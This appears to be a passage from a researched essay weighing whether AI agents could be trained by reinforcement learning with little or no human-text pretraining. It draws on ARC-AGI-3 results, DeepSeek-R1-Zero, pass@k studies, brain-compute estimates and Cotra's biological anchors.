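Smit gives two reasons for the switch. First, the new scoring heavily penalises an agent for taking even two or three times as many actions as a person, so the agent has to explore purposefully. Second, a language model already has the concept of a maze, which StochasticGoose lacked. The designers had removed keys, words and arrows from the games, but they couldn't remove every resemblance to older games.

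*Workspace Optimization* (2026) makes a similar point about its own agent for these games. A pretrained model's strong expectations about what objects mean and what counts as progress let it learn a game within a few hundred actions. But if those expectations are wrong, the model can interpret each new result as confirming its mistake. The Tufa Labs team saw a simple case of this. Their agents would bring the right object to the exit of a maze and then stop, because the last step needed to win seemed to lead outside the maze. A person would just try that step. The agents also sometimes decided that the aim was to run down their own energy bar.

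These mistakes resemble the ones people made in Dubey and colleagues' game with the princess. But on ARC-AGI-3, prior knowledge clearly helped more than it hurt, even though the benchmark's designers had tried to make it useless. This is probably the strongest single piece of evidence for pretraining, because the pretrained models can't have got their advantage from a guide to the games.

### Expensive runs, missing competitors and small worlds

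Astra's runs cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each. Its best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. The foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they finished it. With the standard harness, the run with reasoning set to "none" cost the most, and the run with the most reasoning cost the least.

The approach doesn't have to be expensive, though. ARC Prize doesn't allow internet access during the contest, so entries can't use a model such as Astra. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a top-ranked entry that scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard with one GPU in nine hours. To make the model fit, Frieder removed parts of a pretrained network with 176 billion parameters and stored most of the rest at three bits per number. If the GPU had performed 10¹⁵ FLOP per second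 for the full nine hours, the run would have used about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a tiny fraction of the compute used for pretraining.

These results also don't show that pretraining is enough by itself. The leading models had a lot of RL after pretraining, including on reasoning and computer use. According to the technical report, as of March 2026 the latest pretrained models still did poorly on the foundation's much simpler 2019 puzzles if they answered without step-by-step reasoning. In each contest track, one of Frieder's selected submissions used weights trained further with RL. But Frieder didn't train any weights on the test games, and the system has no learned policy for exploring them. Frieder credits the score to many small design choices rather than to any one component.

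<br>

Some of the models' skill might come from practice on similar games. The technical report warns that a developer could generate millions of imitation puzzles and train a model on them. It also describes how Gemini 3 used the foundation's numbering of colours while solving an older puzzle, even though the question didn't include that numbering. This suggests that such puzzles were common in its training data. If developers trained Astra on games like those in ARC-AGI-3, its score would partly reflect RL on a narrow kind of task, though Astra would still have had to work out the rules of each private game.

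The comparison also lacks a strong competitor trained from scratch. StochasticGoose started each level knowing nothing and had only a few hours to learn, while GPT-6 Astra came from one of the largest training runs in the world. A more serious attempt would use far more compute and let an agent practise on millions of generated games before the test, as DeepMind's Adaptive Agent did in XLand. Tufa Labs tried training a model to predict actions directly from the frames, and Smit says it didn't generalise well, but that was a small team's experiment.

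Still, the contest gave people a good reason to look for an alternative. Faisal counts 8,466 teams across its two tracks, and the rules limited the hardware for playing the games rather than the training method, yet pretrained models won. The best result for a model trained from scratch came in the other track, ARC-AGI-2, where the task is to work out a pattern from a few examples. A model with only 76 million parameters scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, while the winner scored 91.25% on the private one. Because that task has no actions to choose and nothing to explore, the result is evidence that small models can do without human text, but not for RL.

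ARC Prize doesn't regard Astra's score as proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and a definite goal. Each game is also small enough for Astra to write down nearly everything that matters. If pressing a key moves a block once, it will do the same next time, so one observation can establish a rule. No one could write down a Minecraft landscape in full, and a robot may drop a cup that it picked up a minute earlier. In such environments an agent needs repeated practice as well as a good hypothesis, and ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test which kind of training makes that practice more efficient.

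## How much pretraining does RL on language models need?

The models that won on ARC-AGI-3 had gone through both pretraining and RL, so we can't infer from their scores how much pretraining RL needs. Researchers can test this more directly by starting RL earlier in a language model's training. If RL works after pretraining on only a little human text, it becomes more plausible that RL could work without any.

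### What R1-Zero left out

DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason through RL, but it started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had already learned to predict 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. R1-Zero is often cited as an example of RL alone, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that introduced it, encourages this reading by calling the method "pure reinforcement learning". R1-Zero skipped only supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a pretrained model learns to imitate worked answers.

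Pretraining takes about six FLOP per parameter per token. V3-Base uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so its pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The RL stage ran for 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, or 5.3 million in total. Even if the answers averaged 10,000 tokens, RL would have used only about 0.5% as much compute as pretraining.

That small addition raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had given it examples of this during RL.

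The starting score of 15.6% matters because GRPO, the RL algorithm, needs some right answers to learn from. The model writes 16 answers to each question and a program marks them. GRPO then subtracts the group's average mark from each answer's mark and divides by the spread of the marks. If one answer out of 16 is right, it gets a score of 3.9 and each wrong answer gets −0.26. Training makes the right answer much more likely and the others slightly less likely. If all 16 are wrong, they all get a score of zero, and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. At a pass rate of 15.6%, a group of 16 would include at least one right answer 93% of the time.

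DeepSeek partly credits pretraining. The corpus contained a lot of mathematics and code, including written-out reasoning, which let the base model produce plausible solutions for RL to select from. Some web pages in the corpus also contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

The choice of base model makes a large difference. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists an earlier figure of 71.0% for R1-Zero, compared with 47.0% when DeepSeek applied RL to a 32-billion-parameter base model. Size isn't the only factor, though, since a Xiaomi model with only 7 billion parameters reached 56.4%.

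### Starting RL during pretraining

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested how early RL can start. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saved copies along the way, and applied RL to those copies. They rewarded correct final answers and gave a little credit for using the correct format.

The copy that had seen 4 billion tokens correctly answered about 2% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, even with eight worked examples in its prompt. After RL, it correctly answered about 18% without any examples. From 10 billion tokens onwards, RL alone did as well as the standard supervised fine-tuning followed by RL, even though the RL-only model had never trained on the worked solutions to those questions.

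That comparison gave the fine-tuned models one solution per question. When Bansal and colleagues provided all the available solutions, about 23 per question, fine-tuning followed by RL had the best first-attempt score, but fine-tuning alone was best when a model had 8 or 32 attempts. So a variety of good demonstrations still helped in ways that the model's own exploration didn't.

The early results were also unreliable. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs succeeded and others failed, depending only on the random seed. The 18% comes from a successful run. In one failed run at 4 billion tokens, the model learned to format its answers correctly but hardly improved at the problems. Its reward during training looked almost the same as in the successful run, so the researchers needed a separate test to detect the failure.

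On MATH, a set of competition problems, RL still helped, but it remained behind fine-tuning followed by RL throughout pretraining. Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies:

- A model with 4 billion parameters, trained on the same text, started from a higher score but gained no more from RL.
- The original 1-billion-parameter design, trained with an extra 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, gained much more from RL and matched supervised fine-tuning.

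Relevant text therefore helped RL more than a larger model did. The original corpus was already about 20% mathematics, far more than a typical web corpus, so a model trained on ordinary web text would probably need more than 4 billion tokens before RL worked on GSM8K.

More attempts per question didn't make up for a weak starting model either. In a separate test, training with 5 attempts per question eventually reached about the same accuracy as training with 64, usually with less compute.

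### How little compute the early stage takes

Pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10⁹ × 4 × 10⁹ = 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Pretraining V3-Base took nearly 140,000 times that amount. The smaller model's pretraining takes only a few times more compute than Zheng and colleagues' largest agents used to learn a single game.

The RL stage probably used more compute than this. Bansal and colleagues' settings allow for ten passes through about 80,000 questions, with 32 answers per question on each pass, or 25.6 million answers in total. If these averaged 200 tokens, and each token took two FLOP per parameter to generate and six to train on, RL would have used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the model would have trained on more of its own text than human text.

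This result is encouraging for people who want to use less human data, but it weakens the compute argument for using none. A developer who skipped the first 4 billion tokens would save very little compute, and RL would have to make up for what the model would have learned from them.

There is much less evidence about RL on models with less pretraining. A model with random weights and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would produce a particular five-token answer about once in 3 × 10²³ attempts, so it would almost certainly earn no reward for a right answer in 25.6 million attempts.

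In *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025) tried RL on a 60-million-parameter model that they had trained themselves on 70 million tokens. The model summarised a passage for a second model, which answered a question using only the summary. The reward measured how closely that answer matched the correct one. They alternated this task with next-word prediction to keep training stable, but the reward didn't rise in any of four runs, and the model soon produced nonsense. When they started from a published pretrained model of the same design, its summaries improved and it earned more reward.

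| Model before RL | Text seen in pretraining | Result of RL |
|---|---|---|
| Stöpler and colleagues' model, 60 million parameters | 70 million tokens | No increase in reward in four runs |
| Bansal and colleagues' model, 1 billion parameters | 4 billion tokens | GSM8K score rose from about 2% to 18% in a successful run |
| The same model | 10 billion tokens | Matched the standard sequence on GSM8K |
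| DeepSeek-V3-Base, 37 billion parameters in use at a time | 14.8 trillion tokens | AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% |

These rows don't establish a minimum amount of pretraining, because the tasks and models differ. Stöpler and colleagues had little compute, and they suggest trying longer training and other model designs. Their experiment is weak evidence that RL needs more than 70 million tokens of pretraining, and it doesn't test an agent that learns something simpler than English first.

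### Why a few good examples can be enough

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* explains how RL can use something rare in the pretraining data. In its main example, parity, the model has to give the product of a list of bits, each +1 or −1. A short training example contains only the bits and the answer. A long one also contains the running product, so for the bits +1, −1, −1, +1, −1 it continues with +1, −1, +1, +1, −1.

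Each step of a long example is easy, because the model only has to multiply the last result by the next bit. Giving the answer without these steps is very hard to learn, since changing any single bit reverses the answer. Theorists believe that the number of examples a neural network needs to learn to do this grows exponentially with the length of the list.

In one experiment, the lists had 50 bits and a quarter of the examples were long. After millions of examples, the model's most likely answer was still right only half the time, the same as chance. But the model had already learned the long method. When its answers were sampled at random, a quarter were long, and all of those were right. The rest were short guesses, half of them right, so overall accuracy was 62.5%.

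The model doesn't use the long method because stopping early is more common in its training data. All the long examples begin by repeating the first bit, and half of the short ones begin with the same symbol by coincidence. Out of 1,000 examples, 250 long ones and 375 short ones begin this way, so after writing that symbol, the model is more likely to stop than to continue. The two numbers become equal when a third of the examples are long, and the threshold in the experiments was the same.

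RL increases the share of long answers. If the model writes 1,000 answers and the trainers keep only the correct ones, they keep all 250 long answers but only 375 of the 750 short ones, so the long share rises from 25% to 40%. Because that is above a third, the model's most likely response after training on these answers is to work through the steps, and its accuracy rises to 100%.

Each round doubles the ratio of long answers to short ones. If only one example in 1,000 were long, it would take about nine rounds to pass the threshold. The paper proves a version of this for a simplified model, where the whole process is efficient unless long examples are exponentially rare. The researchers saw similar behaviour in multiplication and in Llama models trained on mixtures of short and long solutions to mathematics problems.

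This fits the jump in R1-Zero's score and the small amount of text that Bansal and colleagues' model needed. Starting from nothing is different because if no example is long, the ratio is zero and doubling it has no effect. RL can also start too early, before the model has properly learned the long method. In some of those runs, the answers became longer but accuracy didn't reach 100%.

An agent trained from scratch would have to invent the running product on its own. It might manage this with a curriculum that starts with two bits and adds one at a time, but the paper didn't test that.

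### The case for starting with reward

Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, argue that training a model to predict text before RL does lasting harm. Most text gives the results of people's thinking without the thinking, so a model that sees "3 × 4 = 12" may memorise the answer or pick up a superficial pattern instead of learning to multiply. Han and colleagues suspect this leaves the model with habits of reasoning that later RL can't easily undo.

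The first test was whether six models could use familiar methods in two unfamiliar programming languages. BF has only eight commands, and Befunge programs can run in any direction across a grid. The prompt explained the rules and gave examples. The tasks would be easy in Python, but the models averaged about 12% in BF and 29% in Befunge.

OpenAI's o1, the only one of the six with extensive RL for reasoning, did much better in BF. It copied a five-character input correctly 95% of the time, while GPT-4o never did. But o1 sorted five items only 1% of the time, and no model could write a factorial program in Befunge.

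These results show that the models of 2024 were bad at transferring what they knew, but not that pretraining was the cause, because every model in the test was pretrained. GPT-6 Astra's success in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 also suggests that pretrained models can overcome this weakness.

A second experiment used Go on a 9 × 9 board. One agent learned from scratch by RL. The others first learned to imitate games by the top 100 players, then trained by RL with a penalty for straying from what they had imitated. The agent trained from scratch won 66% of its games against agents with a weak penalty and 92% against agents with a strong one.

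This is better evidence against the penalty than against human data. Han and colleagues accept that without the penalty, and with unlimited training, both kinds of agent could end up playing equally well. They argue that language models need it because they would otherwise learn to produce meaningless text that earns a high reward. But R1-Zero's penalty had a coefficient of only 0.001, compared with 0.1 and 0.5 in the Go experiment, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model every 400 steps. The coefficients aren't directly comparable across such different tasks, but R1-Zero was able to move a long way from its starting point.

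The third experiment started from a pretrained language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model had to pick which of four vectors was perpendicular to a given vector.

| Training | Score on training questions | Score on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 88% | 89% |
| RL only | 94% | 93% |
| Fine-tuning on answers, then RL | 100% | 80% |

Fine-tuning taught the model to state an answer without working it out, and RL didn't restore the missing steps. This supports Han and colleagues' concern about answers without reasoning. But the most successful model had also gone through ordinary pretraining, so the experiment tests only whether to skip fine-tuning, as R1-Zero did.

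Han and colleagues agree that RL from scratch on ordinary language is infeasible, because there are too many possible strings of words. They propose starting with artificial tasks that use very few symbols, such as logic games with randomly generated rules. With ten symbols, random guessing finds a particular five-symbol answer once in 100,000 attempts, which is feasible. The tasks would gradually get harder and use more symbols. Developers would then keep the middle layers of the network, where they expect the reasoning skills to be, and adapt the first and last layers to language.

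They would also store knowledge in a separate memory and give the reasoning network only a little text at a time, to keep it from relying on accidental patterns in long passages. If people filled the memory with books and websites, the complete system would still depend on human data, though the network wouldn't learn to reason by imitating that data.

They cite two earlier findings as support. Training on computer code before ordinary text is already common, which suggests that structured tasks can prepare a network for language. One study also found that a transformer with random inner layers could solve some simple algorithmic tasks when researchers trained only its embedding layers, which convert symbols to and from the network's internal representation.

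Neither finding tests the proposal itself, because Han and colleagues didn't train a reasoning network from scratch on artificial tasks and then move it to language. They leave open which tasks to use and how to transfer the skills, and warn that badly chosen tasks could teach a model narrow habits, just as text might. They also acknowledge that RL takes a lot of compute because the model has to generate its own data. The plan deals sensibly with the search problem, but there is no evidence yet that it would take less compute than pretraining.

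### Rewarding a model for predicting text

Two methods with similar names also bring RL into pretraining, but they keep the human text. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the model reasons before it predicts the next token of an existing passage, and gets a reward if the prediction is right. This turns any text into an RL task whose answer a program can check. The method made the model's predictions more accurate, with steady gains from more compute, and gave later RL a better starting point.

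*RLP* (2025) rewards a model's thought by how much it helps predict the text that follows. In the paper's worked example, four thoughts score −0.80, −0.60, −0.20 and +0.05. Only the last helps, but training compares each score with the average of about −0.39, so the third thought also becomes more likely. The model can therefore learn even when none of its thoughts is useful yet.

RLP avoids the all-or-nothing reward that makes RL from random weights difficult. But the researchers applied it to base models and partly trained checkpoints, which could already produce readable thoughts. Both methods also use extra compute to write out reasoning about text that an ordinary model would just read. According to Ord, a right-or-wrong mark on a prediction carries less information than the token itself. These methods may get more out of human data, but results from them can't show that a model could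 do without it.

Bansal and colleagues combined the two kinds of learning more simply, by averaging an update from RL with one from worked solutions at each step. Given 32 attempts at each problem, the resulting model solved more problems than models trained with any of their other methods that used one solution per problem. But on the first attempt, it did worse than models trained with RL alone or worked solutions alone.

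### Does RL add abilities or sharpen existing ones?

If RL can only make a model more consistent at what it can already do, an agent that starts with no skills seems unable to gain any through RL. Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A base model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. RL might therefore raise the first-attempt score without making any new problems solvable.

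*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) summarises the finding that started the dispute. In 2025, Yue and colleagues found that RL often improved pass@k only when k was small. With many attempts, the base models often did better than the versions trained with RL. This suggests that RL makes a model favour solutions it could already produce and lose some of the less likely ones.

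Newer experiments support this view under some conditions. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) describes a model that had learned from worked examples to write programs for only the simplest tasks. It then made 512 attempts at each of 500 tasks that required combining those skills. None of the 256,000 programs was correct, and RL didn't help. When the worked examples included some combined tasks, RL raised the share of tasks solved within 64 attempts (pass@64) by about 2 percentage points, but the advantage disappeared by 512 attempts.

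The first of these results is expected from GRPO's scoring rule, since a model that never succeeds has nothing to reinforce. It shows that RL couldn't cross that particular gap with a reward only for complete programs, but not what would happen with easier intermediate tasks.

Bansal and colleagues found that applying RL after supervised fine-tuning raised the first-attempt score but slightly lowered pass@32, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts. When they applied RL directly to the pretrained model, both scores rose. They suggest that fine-tuning had already supplied the solutions in the first case, so RL could do little except refine them. However, 32 attempts is a fairly weak test, and the pretrained model might have matched the RL-trained one if given several hundred.

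The amount of pretraining matters too. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), RL helped most when the model had seen some difficult problems but hadn't mastered them. In one such case, pretraining included a limited number of problems with 7 to 10 operations, and RL then raised pass@128 by more than 22 points on problems with 15 to 20 operations. When pretraining covered the harder problems thoroughly, RL added less.

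Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked at which tokens RL changes. RL had raised their small model's first-attempt score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the original model write the answers, but used the RL model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. They differed at only about 4% of tokens, yet these substitutions raised the original model's score to 18.4%. Just making the original model begin with "Alright" raised its score from 10.0% to 13.2%.

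So RL changed few of the model's choices, but those changes mattered. The researchers also tried sharpening the original model directly, with a sampling method that strongly favours answers the model was already likely to give. If one answer is twice as likely as another, the method is meant to make it 16 times as likely. This helped on easier problems but gave no consistent improvement on AIME, so "sharpening" is too simple a description of what RL did, at least for this model. RL also had a drawback. With 256 attempts, the RL model solved 61.4% of the problems, while the combination of the two models solved 67.5%.

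*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile many of these findings. Suppose a problem takes 30 steps and the model gets each step right 70% of the time. It has about a 0.6% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts. If RL raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the model succeeds on about one attempt in five. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem that was practically impossible before.

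RL can also teach a model to combine steps it already knows. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) discusses an experiment in which models learned functions such as f and g separately, then learned through RL to compute f(g(x)), which they had never seen. This differs from the program-writing result, so whether RL can find a new combination probably depends on how close the model already is to producing one.

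A curriculum might help a model learn problems it can't solve at first. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable series of tasks can take a model beyond its original limits. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) cites work in which models learned problems they had never solved before, once they received more detailed rewards. But in its own experiments, models failed to learn some problems even though some of their attempts had earned a reward.

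There is less evidence that RL can teach a language model a completely new operation. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) trained models on basic skills for organising data, then tested them on a structure that also required a skill they hadn't practised, splitting a set of points along a chosen dimension. Their training transferred only weakly.

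But RL in general can do more than sharpen existing skills, since AlphaGo Zero started with none. Most of the language models in this dispute were trained without self-play or search, on a fixed set of problems, with a reward only at the end of each attempt. Their results show the limits of the usual method of RL post-training, and an agent trained from scratch would need a different method.

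## Brains and evolution as evidence

People become generally capable after taking in far less language than a language model does. Dwarkesh Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that someone who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood. Leading models train on tens or hundreds of trillions of tokens, at least 50,000 times as many.

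This is the best argument that a far more efficient way to train an AI exists, since the human brain already learns from so little text. But the argument is only about data, so to compare compute we also need to know how much computation a brain does.

### The computation in a human lifetime

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) considers four ways to estimate the answer, one of which is to count signals. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each carries an average of 0.1 to 1 signals a second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, matching the brain takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP a second.

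In a summary for Open Philanthropy, the foundation that published the report, Carlsmith considers it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP a second is enough. A billion seconds is about 32 years, so a lifetime of learning comes to

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

The table compares this with four language models, using Carlsmith's central estimate and both ends of the range.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Lifetimes at 10¹³ FLOP/s | Lifetimes at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Lifetimes at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
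|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ | 30 | 0.3 | 0.003 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 330 | 3 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2,000 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 50,000 | 500 | 5 |

Grok 4, from July 2025, had the largest known training run that Epoch AI lists. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year. If that growth continued, the largest runs at the end of 2026 would use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 5,000 lifetimes on the central estimate.

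People have a much smaller advantage over language models in compute than in data. On the central estimate, GPT-3 used less compute than a person does in growing up. The brain does about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for every word a person takes in, over 20,000 times the roughly 2 × 10¹¹ that DeepSeek-V3-Base used for every token, though most of the brain's work has nothing to do with words. The best Atari agents also use a lot of computation to learn from very little play.

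### Cotra's two extreme anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used biology to estimate the compute needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that her framework treats compute as a key bottleneck to progress. Cotra called each biological estimate an anchor and combined several, giving more weight to the more plausible ones.

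The lifetime anchor starts from the 10²⁴ FLOP above. Cotra doubted that engineers would match the brain's efficiency, so she raised the figure by a factor of at least 1,000. She still gave this anchor only 5% of the weight.

The evolution anchor is an estimate of what it would cost to rediscover the brain by repeating natural selection. As *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors* explains, it adds up the computation that all animals did, from the first ones with neurons to modern humans. Most of those animals were tiny, so Cotra assumes that the average one did about as much computation as a nematode worm, or 10⁴ FLOP a second. With 10²¹ of them alive at any time, for a period of about 10¹⁶ seconds, the total is

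10⁴ × 10²¹ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives the evolution anchor as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, but Cotra's inputs multiply to 10⁴¹. The lower figure equals 10¹⁷ human lifetimes of brain computation, or 200 trillion times the compute used to train Grok 4.

A developer would probably need far less computation than the estimated total for evolution. Evolution selected animals for having offspring rather than for intelligence, and nearly all the computation took place in worms that were not on the way to becoming intelligent. A developer can also copy what evolution found. However, the estimate covers only nervous systems. Repeating evolution in a simulator would also require simulating bodies and their surroundings, which could take many times more computation than simulating the brains.

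Cotra's worst error turned out to be underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. Cotra expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, based mainly on one study of image recognition. Astral Codex Ten cites a 2025 review by John Crox, which used Epoch AI's data to put the improvement at 200% a year. Over five years, the first rate cuts the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3.7, and the second by a factor of 243. In 2022 Cotra moved the central forecast from the 2050s to 2040. Removing the extreme anchors and keeping only a middle one barely changes the forecast.

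The compute needed to train an agent from scratch depends heavily on whether it can start with something like a newborn's brain. If it can, training may take about 10²⁴ FLOP, but if developers first have to search for that brain, the total could be vastly higher.

### What a newborn brings

In *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that animals owe most of their behaviour to their genes. A foal can walk within hours of birth, and a spider can hunt without being taught, so neither has had time to learn these skills by trial and error. Zador concludes that training an artificial network has to achieve what evolution and learning together achieve in animals, so it is unfair to compare that training with what one animal learns in its lifetime.

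Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in 2025. He regards pretraining as a crude substitute for evolution because it gives a network a starting point from which RL can make progress. A newborn zebra that sent random signals to its muscles, as an untrained RL agent does, wouldn't live long enough to learn to run.

Karpathy was responding to an interview in which Sutton told Patel that animals don't learn from examples of correct behaviour. Nobody shows a squirrel which muscles to move. It tries things, sees what happens, and learns to predict what will happen next. Sutton thinks people learn in the same basic way, with imitation as a small addition, and that anyone who fully understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

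Sutton and Karpathy are partly answering different questions. Sutton describes how an animal learns after birth, while Karpathy asks where its starting point came from. A squirrel could learn everything from consequences and still depend on inherited senses, reflexes and drives. They disagree about whether an artificial agent needs a replacement for that inheritance, and whether human text is a good one. Text is a strange replacement, since it supplies facts about history and chemistry that no animal inherits, but very little about how to move a leg.

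There may be other replacements too. *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers first trained a language model on 160 million tokens of artificial patterns. Each pattern followed a different random rule, which the model had to work out to predict what came next. The model then learned from ordinary data up to 1.6 times as fast as one without this preparation. It also did better than a model prepared on ten times as much web text. So a developer can supply some useful habits of learning without human data, although this model still needed human text afterwards to learn a language.

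### How much can a genome hold?

The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four possible letters and so carries two bits, which gives the genome 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. If the brain has 10¹⁴ synapses, that is one bit for every 17,000 synapses. The genome can't specify the strengths of the connections in an adult brain, or even which neurons connect to which. Zador calls this the genomic bottleneck and infers that the genome must contain general rules for wiring a brain.

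Patel uses the same limit to argue against the idea that evolution is our pretraining. A leading model's parameters take up terabytes, so the genome couldn't carry anything comparable. Patel thinks evolution more likely found good settings for learning and good loss functions (the measures of error or success that the brain tries to improve), and that the equivalent of training the parameters happens after birth.

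But 750 megabytes is enough for some impressive skills. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) cites a guess that AlphaGo Zero's network had 46 million parameters, which would take 92 megabytes at 16 bits each. Less than the full 750 megabytes is available for the brain, because the genome also has to describe the rest of the body and only 1–2% of it codes for proteins. The limit rules out inheriting encyclopedic knowledge, but it leaves room for a foal's ability to walk and a general tendency to see the world as separate objects. Dubey and colleagues' players became much slower when a game hid such objects, although people may learn to see objects in infancy rather than inherit the ability.

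### Two other explanations for the data gap

Children also learn from much more than words. *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* estimates that a child's eyes send the brain about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits by age 12. A corpus of 40 trillion tokens contains about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, so the child has received about 15 times as much information as a model trained on that corpus.

Patel points out that if this were the main explanation, people born blind should be much less intelligent than others, and they aren't. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern notes that deaf or blind people may do much worse on language tasks, but their fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) often remains normal. Gwern also considers whether children learn quickly because they choose what to look at and ask about. In theory, this could account for the entire gap, but what children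 actually choose doesn't seem especially informative.

The brain may also need less data because it is so large. With around 150 trillion synapses, it has about 15 times as many connections as one of the largest language models is rumoured to have parameters, and larger models learn more from each token. Patel tests this explanation with the formula from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, which relates a model's loss L to its number of parameters N and training tokens D:

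L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

Here E, A, B, α and β are constants fitted to real training runs. If the model were infinitely large, the middle term would vanish. A developer could then use less data, letting the last term grow until the loss returned to its original value. With the published constants, this reduces the data needed by a factor of only about ten, far short of 50,000. This suggests that making today's models bigger won't give them a child's efficiency with data. The formula describes transformers, though, so size could still matter in brains.

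### Byrnes's case for a small, cheap learner

Steven Byrnes, who wrote *Foom & Doom 2*, is a physicist who now studies AI safety and the brain at the Astera Institute. He expects a future kind of AI to learn roughly as the brain does and to need very little compute.

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) makes the main argument, which is that a fairly simple algorithm for general intelligence exists and nobody has found it yet. The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, has a similar structure throughout, and Byrnes believes it starts out random and runs a single general learning algorithm. Even if that is wrong, the design of the whole brain has to fit in the genome, and it changed little after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. People with this one design invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah.

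The compute estimate comes from *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, where Byrnes revises Carlsmith's figures downwards to 10¹⁴ synapses, a rate closer to 0.1 signals a second, and 1 FLOP for each signal. This gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP a second for simulating the brain's signals. A program that used the brain's method without imitating its neurons might need perhaps 100 times less compute. Byrnes compares this to multiplying two numbers directly on a laptop, which is far quicker than using the laptop to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator as it multiplies them.

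Byrnes therefore treats 10¹⁴ FLOP a second as a very cautious upper limit, close to the 8.3 × 10¹³ that a gaming GPU, the RTX 4090, can perform. In 2023 Byrnes estimated a 75% chance that one PC with this GPU could run a human-level AI at human speed.

Training would also take little compute. Raising a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain activity as a year of the engineer's work. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes predicts that this kind of AI could reach human level from random weights with a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. A thousandth of GPT-4's training compute would be 2 × 10²² FLOP, which ten data-centre GPUs running at 10¹⁵ FLOP a second each could perform in 23 days. AlphaGo Zero used about as much compute to learn Go in its three-day run.

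If Byrnes is right, training from scratch could overtake today's pretrained models by a huge margin. But the numbers are very uncertain. Byrnes gives no justification for the factor of 100 and chooses not to defend the training estimate in *Foom & Doom 1*. Byrnes has also revised one of the inputs, the most information an adult brain can store, from about 10 gigabytes to 100 after a reader pointed to Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. The new limit exceeds the 16 gigabytes of memory Byrnes had assumed for the GPU, though Byrnes still stands by the overall conclusion.

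The brain's existence is stronger evidence that an efficient algorithm is possible than that anyone will find one soon. Byrnes acknowledges that researchers have not figured out how the cortex works despite decades of work and billions of dollars.

### Would the first version be cheap too?

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied to Byrnes in the Alignment Forum discussion of *Foom & Doom 1* that he expects developers to build a worse version of the algorithm first, which might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime to match top experts. If a lifetime takes 10²⁴ FLOP, that comes to 10²⁷ FLOP, twice what Grok 4 used. The first brain-like AI to reach human level could therefore take about as much compute to train as a large pretrained model, even if later ones ran on a gaming PC.

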